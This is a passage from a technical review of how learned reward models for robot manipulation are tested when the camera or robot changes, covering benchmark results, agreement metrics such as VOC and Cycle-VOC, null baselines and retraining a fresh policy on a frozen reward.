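| PickCube | Fine-tuned | 0.1071 | 0.1061 | 0.0989 | 0.1166 |
| PushCube | Original | 0.2423 | 0.2343 | 0.2624 | 0.2447 |
| PushCube | Fine-tuned | 0.0736 | 0.0970 | 0.1633 | 0.0744 |
| StackCube | Original | 0.2841 | 0.2859 | 0.2946 | 0.3016 |
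| StackCube | Fine-tuned | 0.1395 | 0.1528 | 0.1352 | 0.1414 |
| PegInsertionSide | Original | 0.1612 | 0.1748 | 0.1549 | 0.1684 |
| PegInsertionSide | Fine-tuned | 0.0587 | 0.0893 | 0.1117 | 0.0518 |

On PushCube, the fine-tuned model's error more than doubles between the seen and far azimuths, from 0.0736 to 0.1633. On PegInsertionSide it nearly doubles. On PickCube and StackCube it falls slightly, so someone who tested only one of those two tasks would have concluded that azimuth hardly matters.

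The direction of movement may explain the difference. Lifting a cube looks much the same from every azimuth, but pushing a cube or inserting a peg is mostly horizontal, so the movement looks different as the camera goes around the table. Tu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the difference could also arise because the arm hides more from some angles than from others.

On PushCube and PegInsertionSide, the original Robometer's error varies much less across camera groups than the fine-tuned model's, but it is larger in every group. On PushCube, the fine-tuned model is more accurate even at far azimuths than the original is in any group. Comparing the models by how much their accuracy drops would therefore favour the less accurate one.

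The edge and far cameras were not fully held out. Tu and colleagues saved several versions of each model during training and kept the one with the lowest validation error, and the validation cameras included these groups. The reported errors at edge and far azimuths are therefore probably somewhat too low. Only the changed-field-of-view group was not used to choose a version. On that group, the fine-tuned model did about as well as at seen azimuths, with the largest increase in error on PickCube (from 0.1071 to 0.1166). However, a narrower lens may be an easier change than a new azimuth. Robometer's original training data also included over a million recordings from 21 robot platforms, so it may already have contained angles outside the fine-tuning range.

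AnyviewMeter adds the camera's geometry to the model's input. For each image patch, it computes the line that runs from the camera through that patch into the scene. Six numbers describe the line, three for its direction d and three for its moment m = c × d, where c is the camera's position and × is the cross product. For example, the line from a camera at (2, 0, 0) in the direction (0, 1, 0) has the moment (0, 0, 2). The moment is the same for every point on a line but differs between parallel lines, so the six numbers identify where the line is as well as where it points.

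With one camera on PickCube, adding this geometry reduced the error by 27.0% at seen azimuths, 14.8% at edge azimuths, 13.9% at far azimuths and 21.2% with a changed field of view. The reduction was largest at the seen azimuths, so it is weak evidence that the model became better at handling new positions in particular.

The paper's largest improvements come from using two cameras. At far azimuths on PushCube, two-view scoring had an error of 0.0430, compared with 0.1111 when the fine-tuned model scored each view separately and averaged the results. Both methods had the same pair of views, so this is a fair comparison of how to combine them. But the second camera always stayed in the standard position, so the model never had to rely on an unfamiliar view alone. To show that two-view scoring transfers to new positions, a tester would need to move both cameras. They should also score the standard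 view alone to find out whether the moved camera contributes anything.

Each training comparison is a single run, so the effect of the random seed is unknown. Tu and colleagues also tested AnyviewMeter on recordings of a real arm, but the fixed camera and the wrist camera in that test both supplied training data, so neither camera position was new to the model.

### DiTaR's viewpoint tests

In *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a reward changes when the view changes. Their method, DiTaR, tries to separate the task-relevant parts of a video from the rest, then learns how those parts normally develop. The reward is positive when the robot's recent movement fits this pattern better than it did a few frames earlier.

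Li and colleagues compared it with three other rewards. VIPER scores how probable a video is under a model that predicts future frames, Diffusion Reward uses a similar model's uncertainty, and ReWiND is a progress model that also trains on rewound videos. The next table shows the percentage change in reward when videos of expert behaviour are altered. For camera changes, it gives the size of the change without its sign, and closer to 0 is better. The last two rows are for videos with shuffled segments, which should lower the reward.

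| Alteration | Videos | DiTaR | ReWiND | Diffusion Reward | VIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted camera | MetaWorld (simulated) | 24.3 | 59.5 | 42.8 | 44.6 |
| Camera turned by 8° | MetaWorld | 28.3 | 55.0 | 44.7 | 40.9 |
| Shifted camera | Real | 4.2 | 60.8 | 32.3 | 10.2 |
| Camera turned by 8° | Real | 4.3 | 30.0 | 34.7 | 16.1 |
| Shuffled segments | MetaWorld | −28.9 | −15.9 | +0.5 | −9.3 |
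| Shuffled segments | Real | −7.0 | +19.1 | −1.6 | −11.8 |

The camera rows alone have the same weakness as cross-view spread, because a constant reward would score a perfect 0. The shuffling rows rule out a constant reward, since shuffling would not change it either.

Percentage changes depend on where a reward's zero is. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 is a change of 100%, but if every score were 1 point higher, the same rise would be about 9%. Dividing a reward's response to the camera by its response to shuffling removes this effect. For shifted cameras on MetaWorld, the ratio is about 0.8 for DiTaR, 3.7 for ReWiND and 4.8 for VIPER. DiTaR has a clear advantage, though moving the camera still affects its reward almost as much as shuffling does. On the real videos, the ratio is about 0.6 for DiTaR and 0.9 for VIPER, a much smaller relative gap than the one between their percentage changes of 4.2%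 and 10.2%. These ratios are rough, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the shuffling averages but not in the camera averages.

Li and colleagues also turned the camera by 4° to 32° in ManiSkill, another simulator. ReWiND's reward changed 3.8 times as much as DiTaR's at 4°, 10.7 times as much at 24° and 6.6 times as much at 32°. Rendering the same execution from a second camera was a stronger test, because turning a camera on the spot shifts the scene within the frame but reveals no new side of an object. In that test, DiTaR's reward changed by 3.2% and ReWiND's by 18.5%.

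The training data may explain part of DiTaR's advantage. DiTaR learned mostly from three large collections of real robot videos, with head-mounted and external cameras, while the other methods learned from expert videos of the simulated test tasks. Measuring how much the separation of relevant features contributes would require training all four methods on the same videos. The tests show how stable the rewards are but not how accurate they are from a new camera position, because none of them measures error against true progress.

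### Early viewpoint tests

In *Third-Person Imitation Learning*, Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever (2017) trained a classifier to distinguish expert from non-expert behaviour and used its output as the reward. A second classifier tried to identify which environment each image came from, and training pushed the image features shared by both classifiers towards making this impossible. With the demonstrator's and learner's cameras about 40° apart, the method learned to move a point to a target and to reach with a two-jointed arm. As the angle between the cameras grew, the final reward changed roughly linearly on the point task and more erratically on the arm task. The reward kept training on the learner's own images, so the learner's camera position was not held out.

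Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, used simultaneous views as a training signal. If a and p are images of the same moment from two cameras, and n is an image from a different moment in the same sequence, the encoder f should satisfy

‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + α < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²,

where α is a safety margin. This pulls different views of one moment together and pushes different moments apart, even when they look alike. In a test of matching stages between videos of people pouring, the error was 18.8% with two views and 25.8% with one, compared with 28.1% for random matching. A real arm then learned to pour beads from a single video of a human, using distance in this feature space as its reward. Its training data included about 20 minutes of robot arms handling cups, and the robot videos came from two robot cameras, so neither the robot nor its camera was clearly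 new. The method also needs synchronised views. Sermanet and colleagues obtained them with two people holding smartphones, but *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey, notes that this can be difficult in complex environments.

The 2017 reaching test also shows how easily changes get mixed together. Stadie and colleagues changed the camera angle, arm length and target colour between the demonstrator's version and the learner's. Moving the camera also turned a largely grey background about 30% black. A lower score could have come from any of these changes.

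### Changing the robot and the camera separately, then together

The same confusion arises whenever a new robot comes with its own camera mount, as in RoboValue. Separating the effect of the robot from that of the camera position requires four tests, one for each combination of a familiar or new robot and a familiar or new camera position.

Suppose the score is the rank correlation between the reward and true progress. The results below are invented.

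| | Familiar camera | New camera |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar embodiment | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| New embodiment | 0.82 | 0.45 |

The new embodiment alone lowers the score by 0.08, and the new camera alone lowers it by 0.10. If the losses added up, the score with both would be 0.90 − 0.08 − 0.10 = 0.72. The actual score is 0.45, which is 0.27 lower. Statisticians call this extra loss an interaction. It also appears if we multiply the proportions that remain instead of adding the losses, since that predicts a score of 0.90 × (0.82/0.90) × (0.80/0.90) ≈ 0.73.

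An interaction like this could arise if the encoder uses a familiar gripper to infer the angle of a new camera, and a familiar camera angle to locate a new gripper. When both are new, it has neither cue. A tester who changed only one factor at a time would expect 0.72 when both change, far above the actual 0.45. Running only the new robot with its own camera would reveal the drop to 0.45 but not its cause.

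Experimenters are most likely to skip testing the familiar robot with the new camera position, because it requires filming the old robot from the new robot's camera mount. For external cameras, this only requires placing a tripod in the same spot. For wrist cameras, the closest match is to mount the same camera at the same distance and angle from the fingertips. The training data should contain only familiar robots filmed from familiar camera positions, since a position already used to film other robots in training isn't new.

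The interaction is less certain than any of the four scores because it combines all their errors. If each score has an independent standard error of 0.03, the interaction's standard error is √(4 × 0.03²) = 0.06, so an extra loss of 0.27 would be easy to distinguish from noise. If each score's standard error were 0.10, the interaction's would be 0.20, which is too large to distinguish that loss clearly. When the scores come from newly trained policies, the experimenter should move only the reward's camera and leave the policy's input unchanged, because policies can also be sensitive to viewpoint. In *VersaCamVLA* (2026), new camera positions cut one policy's success rate by 16 percentage points.

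## Scoring the reward on recorded trajectories

A tester can learn a lot about a reward before training a policy on it. The least demanding test runs the frozen reward on stored videos of the new embodiment and compares its scores with labels of how well each attempt went. This doesn't require running a robot, and the same videos can be used to test any number of rewards.

The available labels limit what the test can measure. Every video gives the time order of its frames, but someone usually has to watch it to mark it as a success or failure or to rate it on a scale. The true progress at every frame is rarely available outside a simulator.

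### Four measures of agreement

Suppose two rewards score five frames of a successful video.

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Frame 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True progress | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Reward A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Reward B | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between the scores ŷ and the labels y:

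MAE = (1/N) Σ_i |ŷ_i − y_i|

The mean absolute error (MAE) is 0.30 for reward A and 0.08 for reward B. A's larger error doesn't change which policy is best, because A's scores are the true values multiplied by a positive constant, 0.4. MAE is the right measure when exact values matter, such as when a score has to cross a threshold to trigger a bonus.

Kendall's tau depends only on order. It is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Five frames make ten pairs. Reward A orders all ten correctly, so its tau is 1. Reward B misorders only one pair, scoring frame 3 above frame 4, so its tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

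Value-order correlation (VOC) also depends only on order, but it compares the scores with time. It is the rank correlation between a reward's scores along a successful video and the time order of the frames. With n frames and no ties, it equals

1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a frame's rank by score and its rank by time. Reward B swaps frames 3 and 4, so Σ d² = 2 and its VOC is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Reward A's is 1. VOC needs no progress labels, which makes it popular, but it assumes that later always means better.

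Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that a reward puts in the right order, and it is most useful for comparing whole videos. Suppose a success, a half-finished attempt and a complete failure end with scores of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5. The reward orders two of the three pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 67% and its Kendall's tau is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. Without ties, tau is twice the accuracy minus 1, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 50% and a tau of about 0.

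Scoring a reward by comparing pairs of trajectories requires a rule for ties. In RoboValue, Liu, Du and colleagues compare every success with every failure of the same task and count a tie as an error, so a constant reward gets 0%. RoboReward-4B gets 28.10%, far below what guessing would get. Ties probably explain much of this, because the model can give only five different scores, and a scale that coarse often gives a success and a near-success the same score.

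### Distances between reward functions

A reward distance compares two reward functions directly, over a chosen set of transitions from one state to another. The best known is EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. To remove shaping, EPIC adds to each reward R(s, a, s′) the average of

γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)

over random actions A and random states S and S′. If a reward contains a potential, it cancels out in this sum. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards and turns it into a distance:

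D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* proves that the distance limits how much worse the learned reward's best policy can be than the true reward's, and finds that it predicts how well trained policies perform, even in unseen environments.

EPIC is hard to use on robot videos. It compares a learned reward with the ground-truth reward, which usually restricts it to simulators, and the result depends on which transitions the tester includes. Suppose the converted true rewards of four transitions are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the converted learned rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 0. The EPIC distance is 0 over the first three transitions and 0.66 over all four. If only the new robot ever makes the fourth transition, a tester who samples from the old robot's recordings will miss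 the error.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that pairing states at random also makes EPIC query a learned reward outside its training distribution, where its values are inaccurate. For a reward based on images, a tester would have to render transitions that no robot could make.

### Why a clock scores a perfect VOC

A null reward has no knowledge of the task and serves as a baseline. One example is a clock that outputs the fraction of the video elapsed. Its scores rise with every frame, so its VOC on a successful video is 1, whatever the robot, camera or task. A high VOC on a new embodiment is therefore weak evidence of transfer until the tester has shown that the learned reward does more than track elapsed time.

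Ordinary training can produce a reward model that mostly tracks elapsed time. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), which calls for more recordings of bad robot behaviour, describes how the progress model ReWiND learns. For frame t of a successful video with T frames, the training target is t/T, the fraction of the video that has elapsed. Only the artificial failures in the training data, where the target is 0, penalise a model for tracking time.

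Liu, Du and colleagues introduced Cycle-VOC, which exposes this shortcut by playing a successful video forward and then backward. A five-frame video becomes frames 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. True progress rises and then falls, but a reward that only tracks elapsed time rises throughout. Its correlation with the correct order is 1 in the forward half and −1 in the backward half, averaging 0.

TOPReward-32B shows how much this can matter. TOPReward involves no reward training. It gives a general vision-language model (one that takes images and text) the video so far and the instruction, then uses the log-probability of the answer "True" to a question about completion. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the 32B version scores 93.59 on VOC and 25.32 on Cycle-VOC. If its forward half matches its VOC, its backward half must be about −43, which would mean its scores mostly kept rising while the robot's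 work was being undone. Liu, Du and colleagues had removed the written timestamps from the input, so the model was not simply reading the time.

If a reward scores each image separately, its Cycle-VOC equals its VOC, because each image gets the same score whichever way the video plays. LIV, the only single-image model in RoboValue, scores 8.33 on both. The distance-to-goal rewards in XIRL also score single images, so reversed playback would add nothing to their evaluation. Such a reward can still depend on something visible that changes with time. If a candle burns down during every demonstration, a reward that measures the candle will score perfectly in both directions. Detecting this would need a recording in which the candle burns down while the task goes wrong.

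### RoboValue's three settings

RoboValue has 2,792 test recordings of 35 tasks in three settings: the standard setting, new robots, and new environments, where the standard robot works in a changed scene. For the real-world new environments, Liu, Du and colleagues changed the tablecloth and the lighting and added two to four irrelevant objects. The robot and the scene never change together, so their effects can be compared.

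The next table shows success accuracy, VOC and Cycle-VOC. Success accuracy is pairwise accuracy based on the average score over the last 2% of each video. Each cell gives the results for the standard setting, the new robot and the new environment, in that order. Simulated and real tasks have equal weight.

| Reward | Success accuracy (%) | VOC | Cycle-VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.43 / 90.25 / 88.83 | 98.51 / 98.63 / 97.38 | 96.23 / 96.45 / 92.45 |
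| Robometer-4B | 81.29 / 85.42 / 79.14 | 86.05 / 86.79 / 81.38 | 89.43 / 90.04 / 85.50 |
| TOPReward-8B | 67.02 / 73.57 / 56.47 | 81.54 / 89.82 / 63.94 | 38.76 / 43.37 / 24.97 |
| TOPReward-32B | 59.81 / 71.07 / 59.92 | 93.59 / 93.82 / 92.55 | 25.32 / 54.42 / 26.04 |
| ProcVLM-2B, adapted to one demonstration | 83.04 / 84.01 / 72.45 | 91.40 / 86.40 / 77.84 | 91.23 / 86.08 / 76.48 |
| Linear (a clock) | 51.33 / 42.79 / 47.46 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
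| Random | 52.34 / 41.87 / 51.29 | 0.21 / −0.05 / 0.07 | −0.38 / −0.31 / −0.12 |
| Constant | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

The clock has a higher VOC than any of the models. It scores 100 on the long tasks with recurring scenes, which are supposed to test memory, and 100 on a measure of how steadily the score changes. It scores 75.45 on a measure of whether the same subtask earns the same credit in a different order, compared with 67.41 for the best model. Without these reference rows, a reader could mistake any of these four results for evidence of understanding.

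Changing the scene generally did more harm than changing the robot. Of the 17 models tested without a demonstration, 13 had lower success accuracy in the new environments than in the standard setting, and 13 had higher accuracy on the new robots. Another seven entries could use one demonstration of each task, recorded with the standard robot in the standard scene, and all seven lost accuracy in the new environments. ProcVLM-2B lost more than ten points there but none on the new robot. Liu, Du and colleagues suggest that some of the demonstration-based models' judgements remain tied to the demonstration's visual context.

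RoboValue also tests whether a reward depends on the instruction. It scores the same successful video under the correct instruction and four altered ones, which change the object, the action, the placement or a constraint. A model passes if its score rises most under the correct instruction. Random guessing passes about a fifth of the time. Robo-Dopamine 2.0-8B Preview, one of the models given a demonstration, reached a success accuracy of 86.36% but passed the instruction test on only 1.23% of videos. In most comparisons, its score rose by the same amount under the correct and altered instructions, so the score probably measured how closely the video resembled the demonstration.

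### What a higher score on a new robot means

Robometer-4B's success accuracy rose from 81.29% on the standard robots to 85.42% on the new ones. The most likely explanation, for this model and the others that improved, is that the new robots' recordings were easier to judge.

One reason may be the mix of recordings. For a task in which a robot puts four pens in a holder, the standard setting has 100 recordings, including successes in unusual orders, errors that the robot corrects and errors that it tries but fails to correct. The new robot has only 20 recordings, ten ordinary successes and ten errors that it doesn't try to correct, which are probably easier to tell apart. The new environment has the same mix as the new robot, so comparing those two results is fairer than comparing either with the standard setting. Robometer-4B gets 85.42% and 79.14%, and TOPReward-8B gets 73.57% and 56.47%.

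Small samples matter too. Ten successes and ten failures make 100 pairs but only 20 independent recordings. For a random reward with n successes and m failures, the standard deviation of pairwise accuracy is

√((n + m + 1) / (12nm)),

which is about 13 percentage points for ten of each. Averaging over many tasks reduces this, yet RoboValue's random reward still won only 41.87% of pairs on the new robots. It ignores the videos, so its expected result is 50%, and the missing eight points are chance. Accuracies near 85% usually vary less, but a rise of four points is still too small to interpret by itself.

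VOC can also rise because the new robot's operator pauses less. Suppose an operator pauses in the middle of a five-frame video, so true progress is 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. A reward that matches this progress exactly has a VOC of only 0.89, because the three middle scores are tied while the frame numbers keep increasing. A steadier operator would raise VOC even for a perfect reward. This could explain TOPReward-8B's increase from 81.54 to 89.82.

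A high score on a new embodiment can show that the reward does better than the null rewards on those recordings. To measure how much the change of embodiment lowers the score, a tester must also score the same videos with a same-embodiment reward. If the transferred reward gets 85% and the same-embodiment reward gets 95%, the loss is ten points, even if the transferred reward got only 81% on its original robots.

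### Uneven errors across robots and cameras

An average over many robots can hide large failures on some of them. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models on RoboRewardBench, a set of 2,831 examples with 14 types of embodiment. Each example pairs a video with an instruction and a human-checked rating from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). If all five ratings were equally common, always answering 3 would give a mean absolute error (MAE) of 1.2, and guessing at random would give 1.6.

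RoboReward 8B, which Lee and colleagues trained, had the lowest overall MAE at 0.665. GPT-5 came third with 0.811 and Gemini 3 Pro fifth with 0.851. The next table shows how much the errors vary by source. An external camera stands beside the robot, and an egocentric one sees the scene from the robot's own position.

| Source of the videos | Robot | Camera | Model and MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin VIOLA | Franka | External | GPT-5: 0.283 |
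| Berkeley RPT | Franka | Egocentric | GPT-5: 1.174; Gemini 3 Pro: 0.395 |
| KAIST Nonprehensile Objects | Franka | External | Gemini 3 Pro: 1.491 |
| Tokyo PR2 Tabletop | PR2 | External | GPT-5: 1.366 |
| UCSD Pick Place | xArm | External | Gemini 3 Pro: 0.37 |
| Berkeley MVP | xArm | Egocentric | Gemini 3 Pro: 1.394 |
| UTokyo xArm Bimanual | Two xArms | Egocentric | RoboReward 8B: 1.394 |

The type of robot doesn't explain the pattern of errors, because GPT-5's error is four times as large on one set of Franka videos as on another. The camera doesn't explain it either, because Gemini 3 Pro does well on one egocentric set and badly on another. The sources also differ in tasks, objects and rooms, and most of those shown have fewer than 100 test examples. To find out what causes an error, a tester would have to change one of these factors at a time.

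RoboRewardBench also does not test the RoboReward models on held-out embodiments. Lee and colleagues used different task descriptions in the training and test sets, but every test source supplied training videos too. RoboReward 8B was trained on videos of the pair of xArms and still made large errors on them.

Most public recordings show successes, so Lee and colleagues had to create many of the failures. They paired successful videos with instructions that the robot had not fulfilled, and they cut other videos short. Removing these artificial failures from the training data raised the MAE of the smaller RoboReward 4B on the whole benchmark from 0.845 to 1.450. On RoboArena, which has natural failures, the error was almost the same with the artificial failures (0.806) as without them (0.797). Some of the overall gain may therefore come from training on the same kinds of artificial failure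 that appear in the test. Shortened videos have another weakness, because a reward that measured only video length could rank them below the full versions.

A reward's accuracy on recordings has some connection to how well it trains policies. In three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward's accuracy on held-out recordings and the success of policies trained with it. On a real WidowX arm, their policy moved a toy monkey onto a towel in 5% of trials before this training, 50% after training with RoboReward 8B, and 75% after training with human ratings. Training with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which has a higher MAE on the benchmark (0.906), raised success to only 10%. RoboReward's training data included thousands of WidowX videos, so this result is weak evidence about new robots. On other tasks, a reward can be accurate on recordings and still train a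 poor policy.

### Failures that still earn high scores

High scores for bad behaviour are the most damaging errors in training, because the policy learns to repeat whatever earns them. Lee and colleagues found that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 both to a robot that had collapsed beside a closed drawer and to one that was still holding the monkey above the towel.

Tian and colleagues looked for such errors in recordings from RoboArena, where people rate and compare attempts by different robot policies at the same task. They tested ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine and GVL, which here used GPT-5 to score frames. They summed each model's scores over a video and compared the resulting ranking with the human one. The models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs correctly on picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% on tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard. Guessing would give 50%.

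Two further recordings contain errors that some or all of the models did not penalize. In one, a robot was told to lift the lid off a bowl without hitting the bowl. It lifted the lid but knocked the bowl while moving the lid towards the table, and all three models' scores kept rising through the collision. In the other, a robot spilled some nuts outside the plate while pouring them from a cup, and the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising through the spill. VOC would not reveal either error, because the robot makes progress from beginning to end in both recordings.

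Summing the scores over frames makes the ranking test harder to interpret, because a long failure can outscore a short success. A success that takes 40 frames at an average score of 0.5 totals 20, while a robot that stalls at 0.4 for 100 frames totals 40. When attempts differ in length, some of the disagreement with people's rankings may come from the summing. Using only the last frame's score would avoid this, but it could miss a collision partway through.

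Tian and colleagues then gave GVL examples of failure before it scored new videos. Written descriptions hardly helped. Adding videos of real failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding frame-by-frame scores for those failures raised it by about 10% on pouring and tool use. The examples came from the same tasks as the test videos, so it is unclear how much they would help with an unfamiliar task.

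RoboValue's recovery test uses three videos of the same error to check whether a model's score reflects the result of the robot's actions or just the activity. In the pen task, the blue pen slips from the gripper. The robot then either makes the insertion movement with an empty gripper, picks the pen up and inserts it, or tries to pick it up and fails. GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose after 89.1% of successful recoveries but fell after only 48.4% of failed ones, which is close to chance. Model scores were also poor at showing when an error began. The largest drop in Flora's score missed the start of the error by 25.46% of the video's length on average, compared with 32.18% for random scores. Liu, Du and colleagues report the recovery test only for the standard setting, so it is unknown how these results change with a new robot.

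### Which recordings a test set needs

Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey that a set of clean successes can't show whether a reward tracks progress or elapsed time, so they recommend including failures, reversals, pauses and recoveries. The table combines these with the errors that the other studies found. Every recording should show the held-out embodiment.

| Recording | Correct scores | Kind of reward that gets it wrong |
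|---|---|---|
| The robot pauses, then succeeds | Flat during the pause | A clock |
| The robot drops the object halfway | Fall when it drops | A clock |
| The robot completes the movements with an empty gripper | No further rise | One that follows the arm and ignores the object |
| The robot tries to correct an error and fails | No lasting rise | One that responds to activity |
| The robot corrects an error and succeeds | Rise again | One that treats every error as final |
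| The robot holds the object just above the target | Below a success | One that measures closeness in the image |
| The robot handles the wrong object | Stay low | One that ignores the instruction |
| The robot reaches the goal but spills or hits something | Below a clean success | One that judges only the final state |
| The scene looks the same after more work is done | Higher than before | One that sees only single images |

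A reversed copy of each success is a useful addition, but it can't replace a recording of a real setback. When a robot drops a pen, the arm keeps moving forward and the pen lands somewhere new, which never happens in a reversed video.

The tester should record the same mix with the familiar robots, so that differences in difficulty don't cause differences in scores. Successes and failures should also have similar lengths, because if failures always run until the time limit, a reward can identify them by counting frames. Scoring the whole set with a constant reward, and with one that equals the elapsed seconds, will show which measures a reward can pass without any information about the robot.

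## Training a new policy on the frozen reward

The retraining test trains a newly initialised policy on the frozen reward and scores that policy with the ground-truth reward, which covers states that recordings miss. Many reward-learning methods train a policy alongside the reward, and researchers often report only that policy's performance. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) argue in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that if a second policy cannot be trained from scratch on the reward, the method has learned a policy rather than a reward.

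### How to run the test

1. Freeze the reward. This includes the network's weights and every other number that affects the score, such as the goal embedding, the scaling constant and any averages that normalise the output.
2. Give the held-out embodiment a new policy with random weights and no stored experience.
3. Train the policy on the learned reward alone.
4. At regular intervals, pause training and score the policy by the ground-truth reward. Zakka and colleagues did this every 5,000 steps, with the policy's random exploration switched off.
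5. Repeat with new random seeds.

The third step is easy to break by accident because the ground-truth reward can leak in through the rule that ends an attempt. Suppose an attempt lasts 100 steps but stops early if all the blocks are in the zone. With a constant reward of −1 per step, a policy that finishes at step 40 gets −40 and one that never finishes gets −100, so the policy learns the task even though the reward contains no information about the task. XIRL's reward is a negative squared distance, which is never above 0, so early stopping would improve its results in the same way. The safest choice is to give every attempt the same length.

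Recording the learned reward during training is also worthwhile. If its total keeps rising while the ground-truth score stays flat or falls, the policy has found states that the learned reward overvalues.

The test takes little compute in a small simulator. Zakka and colleagues trained policies in X-MAGICAL on a desktop computer with one graphics card, with up to five runs in parallel. A run took from 27 minutes for the long stick to just under four hours for the gripper. At that rate, testing four rewards on the gripper with five seeds each would take about 16 hours.

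### Why a policy reaches states that no recording shows

At first, a new policy acts almost at random, so the robot knocks objects into corners and holds its arm in positions that no demonstrator used. Later, the policy moves towards whatever scores highest, so a few large errors in the reward matter more than its average error.

Suppose the robot can reach 100 states that don't appear in any recording. Their true reward is 0, and the learned reward's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learned reward would look unbiased on a random sample of these states. But the largest of the 100 errors is about 2.5 on average, and a policy that maximises the learned reward will go to the state with that error. If the goal scores only 2, the policy will choose that state over the goal.

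McKinney and colleagues found this kind of error in a small grid world with two rooms joined by a doorway. The agent earns the ground-truth reward by staying in the inside room. The original policy, which trained alongside the reward, mostly stayed there, so the data contained little about the outside room. As a result, the learned reward sometimes had false peaks in the outside room. Some retrained policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with scores near zero.

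When the reward was the average of five networks, every retrained policy in this environment did at least as well as its original. In the example with 100 states, averaging five networks with independent errors would reduce the largest error from about 2.5 to 1.1, which is below the goal's score. The original policies performed about the same with one network as with five, so an experimenter who evaluated only the original policies would have seen no reason to use five.

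Averaging may help less with a new embodiment, because five networks trained on videos of the same robots may all misjudge an unfamiliar gripper in the same way. Averaging does not remove a shared error.

### Shaping that fits only the old body

A reward can also mislead a new robot in states that the old robot visited often. This happens if the reward depends on the old robot's dynamics. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, traced the problem to potential-based shaping. Shaping is harmless when it depends on the state that the robot actually reaches. But a reward that receives only the current state and the action has to assume where the action leads, so it contains the term

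γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s),

where T(s, a) is the next state under the old dynamics. For a robot with different dynamics, this is no longer potential-based shaping.

Take a robot on a track with positions 0 to 3 and a wall at each end. The true reward is 1 for every step that begins at position 3 and 0 otherwise. The learned reward adds shaping with a potential of twice the position, without discounting. The old robot moves right on the command "forward" and left on "reverse", so the learned reward has these values:

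| Command | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Reverse | 0 | −2 | −2 | −1 |

In a ten-step attempt from position 0, the old robot does best by always driving forward, which earns it 13 points from the learned reward and 7 from the true one. Suppose the new robot's motor is mounted backwards, so "forward" moves it left. If it drives forward from position 0, it pushes against the wall and gets 2 points per step from the learned reward, or 20 in total. Reversing to position 3 and staying there gets it −11. The learned reward therefore trains it to push against the wall, where its true score is 0 instead of 7.

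Fu and colleagues' method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), tries to separate the shaping from the task. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from those of a learning policy, while the policy trains to make its steps look like the expert's. The classifier's estimate that a step came from the expert is

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. If f can be any function of state and action, then at the optimum it measures how good each action is compared with the expert's behaviour under the training dynamics. AIRL instead restricts it to

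f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function h can absorb the shaping, and the experimenter keeps only g as the reward. Fu and colleagues proved that if a state-only reward gives the right optimal policy under one set of dynamics, it does so under every set, provided the true reward depends only on the state and the dynamics meet a condition on how the states connect.

In one retraining test, AIRL learned a reward from the behaviour of a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run. The experimenters then shrank and disabled two of the ant's legs and trained a new policy on that reward. Under the new policy, the ant turned to face forward and crawled on its hind legs, a gait that no demonstration contained. The policy averaged 130.3 over five runs, compared with 315.5 for a policy trained on the ground-truth reward. An imitation policy copied from the intact ant scored −58.8. Rewards from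 an earlier method also failed, with scores of about −44. In a second test, the experimenters moved a wall in a maze, and only the state-only AIRL reward consistently led the new policy to the goal.

A reward that scores video images doesn't receive the robot's commands, so it avoids the error in the track example. But the theorem assumes that both robots share states, whereas images of a new body may be unlike any in the training data. A progress model trained on elapsed time can also depend on the old body's dynamics, because it scores a state by how much of the demonstrator's video was left. For example, a long stick can push three blocks lined up below the zone into it at once, but a gripper may need three trips.

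### Better original policies and worse retrained ones

McKinney and colleagues showed that the original policy's performance can be a misleading guide to the reward's quality. In their experiment, a program compared pairs of short clips of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, usually choosing the clip with the higher ground-truth reward. The reward network learned from these choices. The original policy trained on the reward while the reward was still changing, and supplied new clips for comparison.

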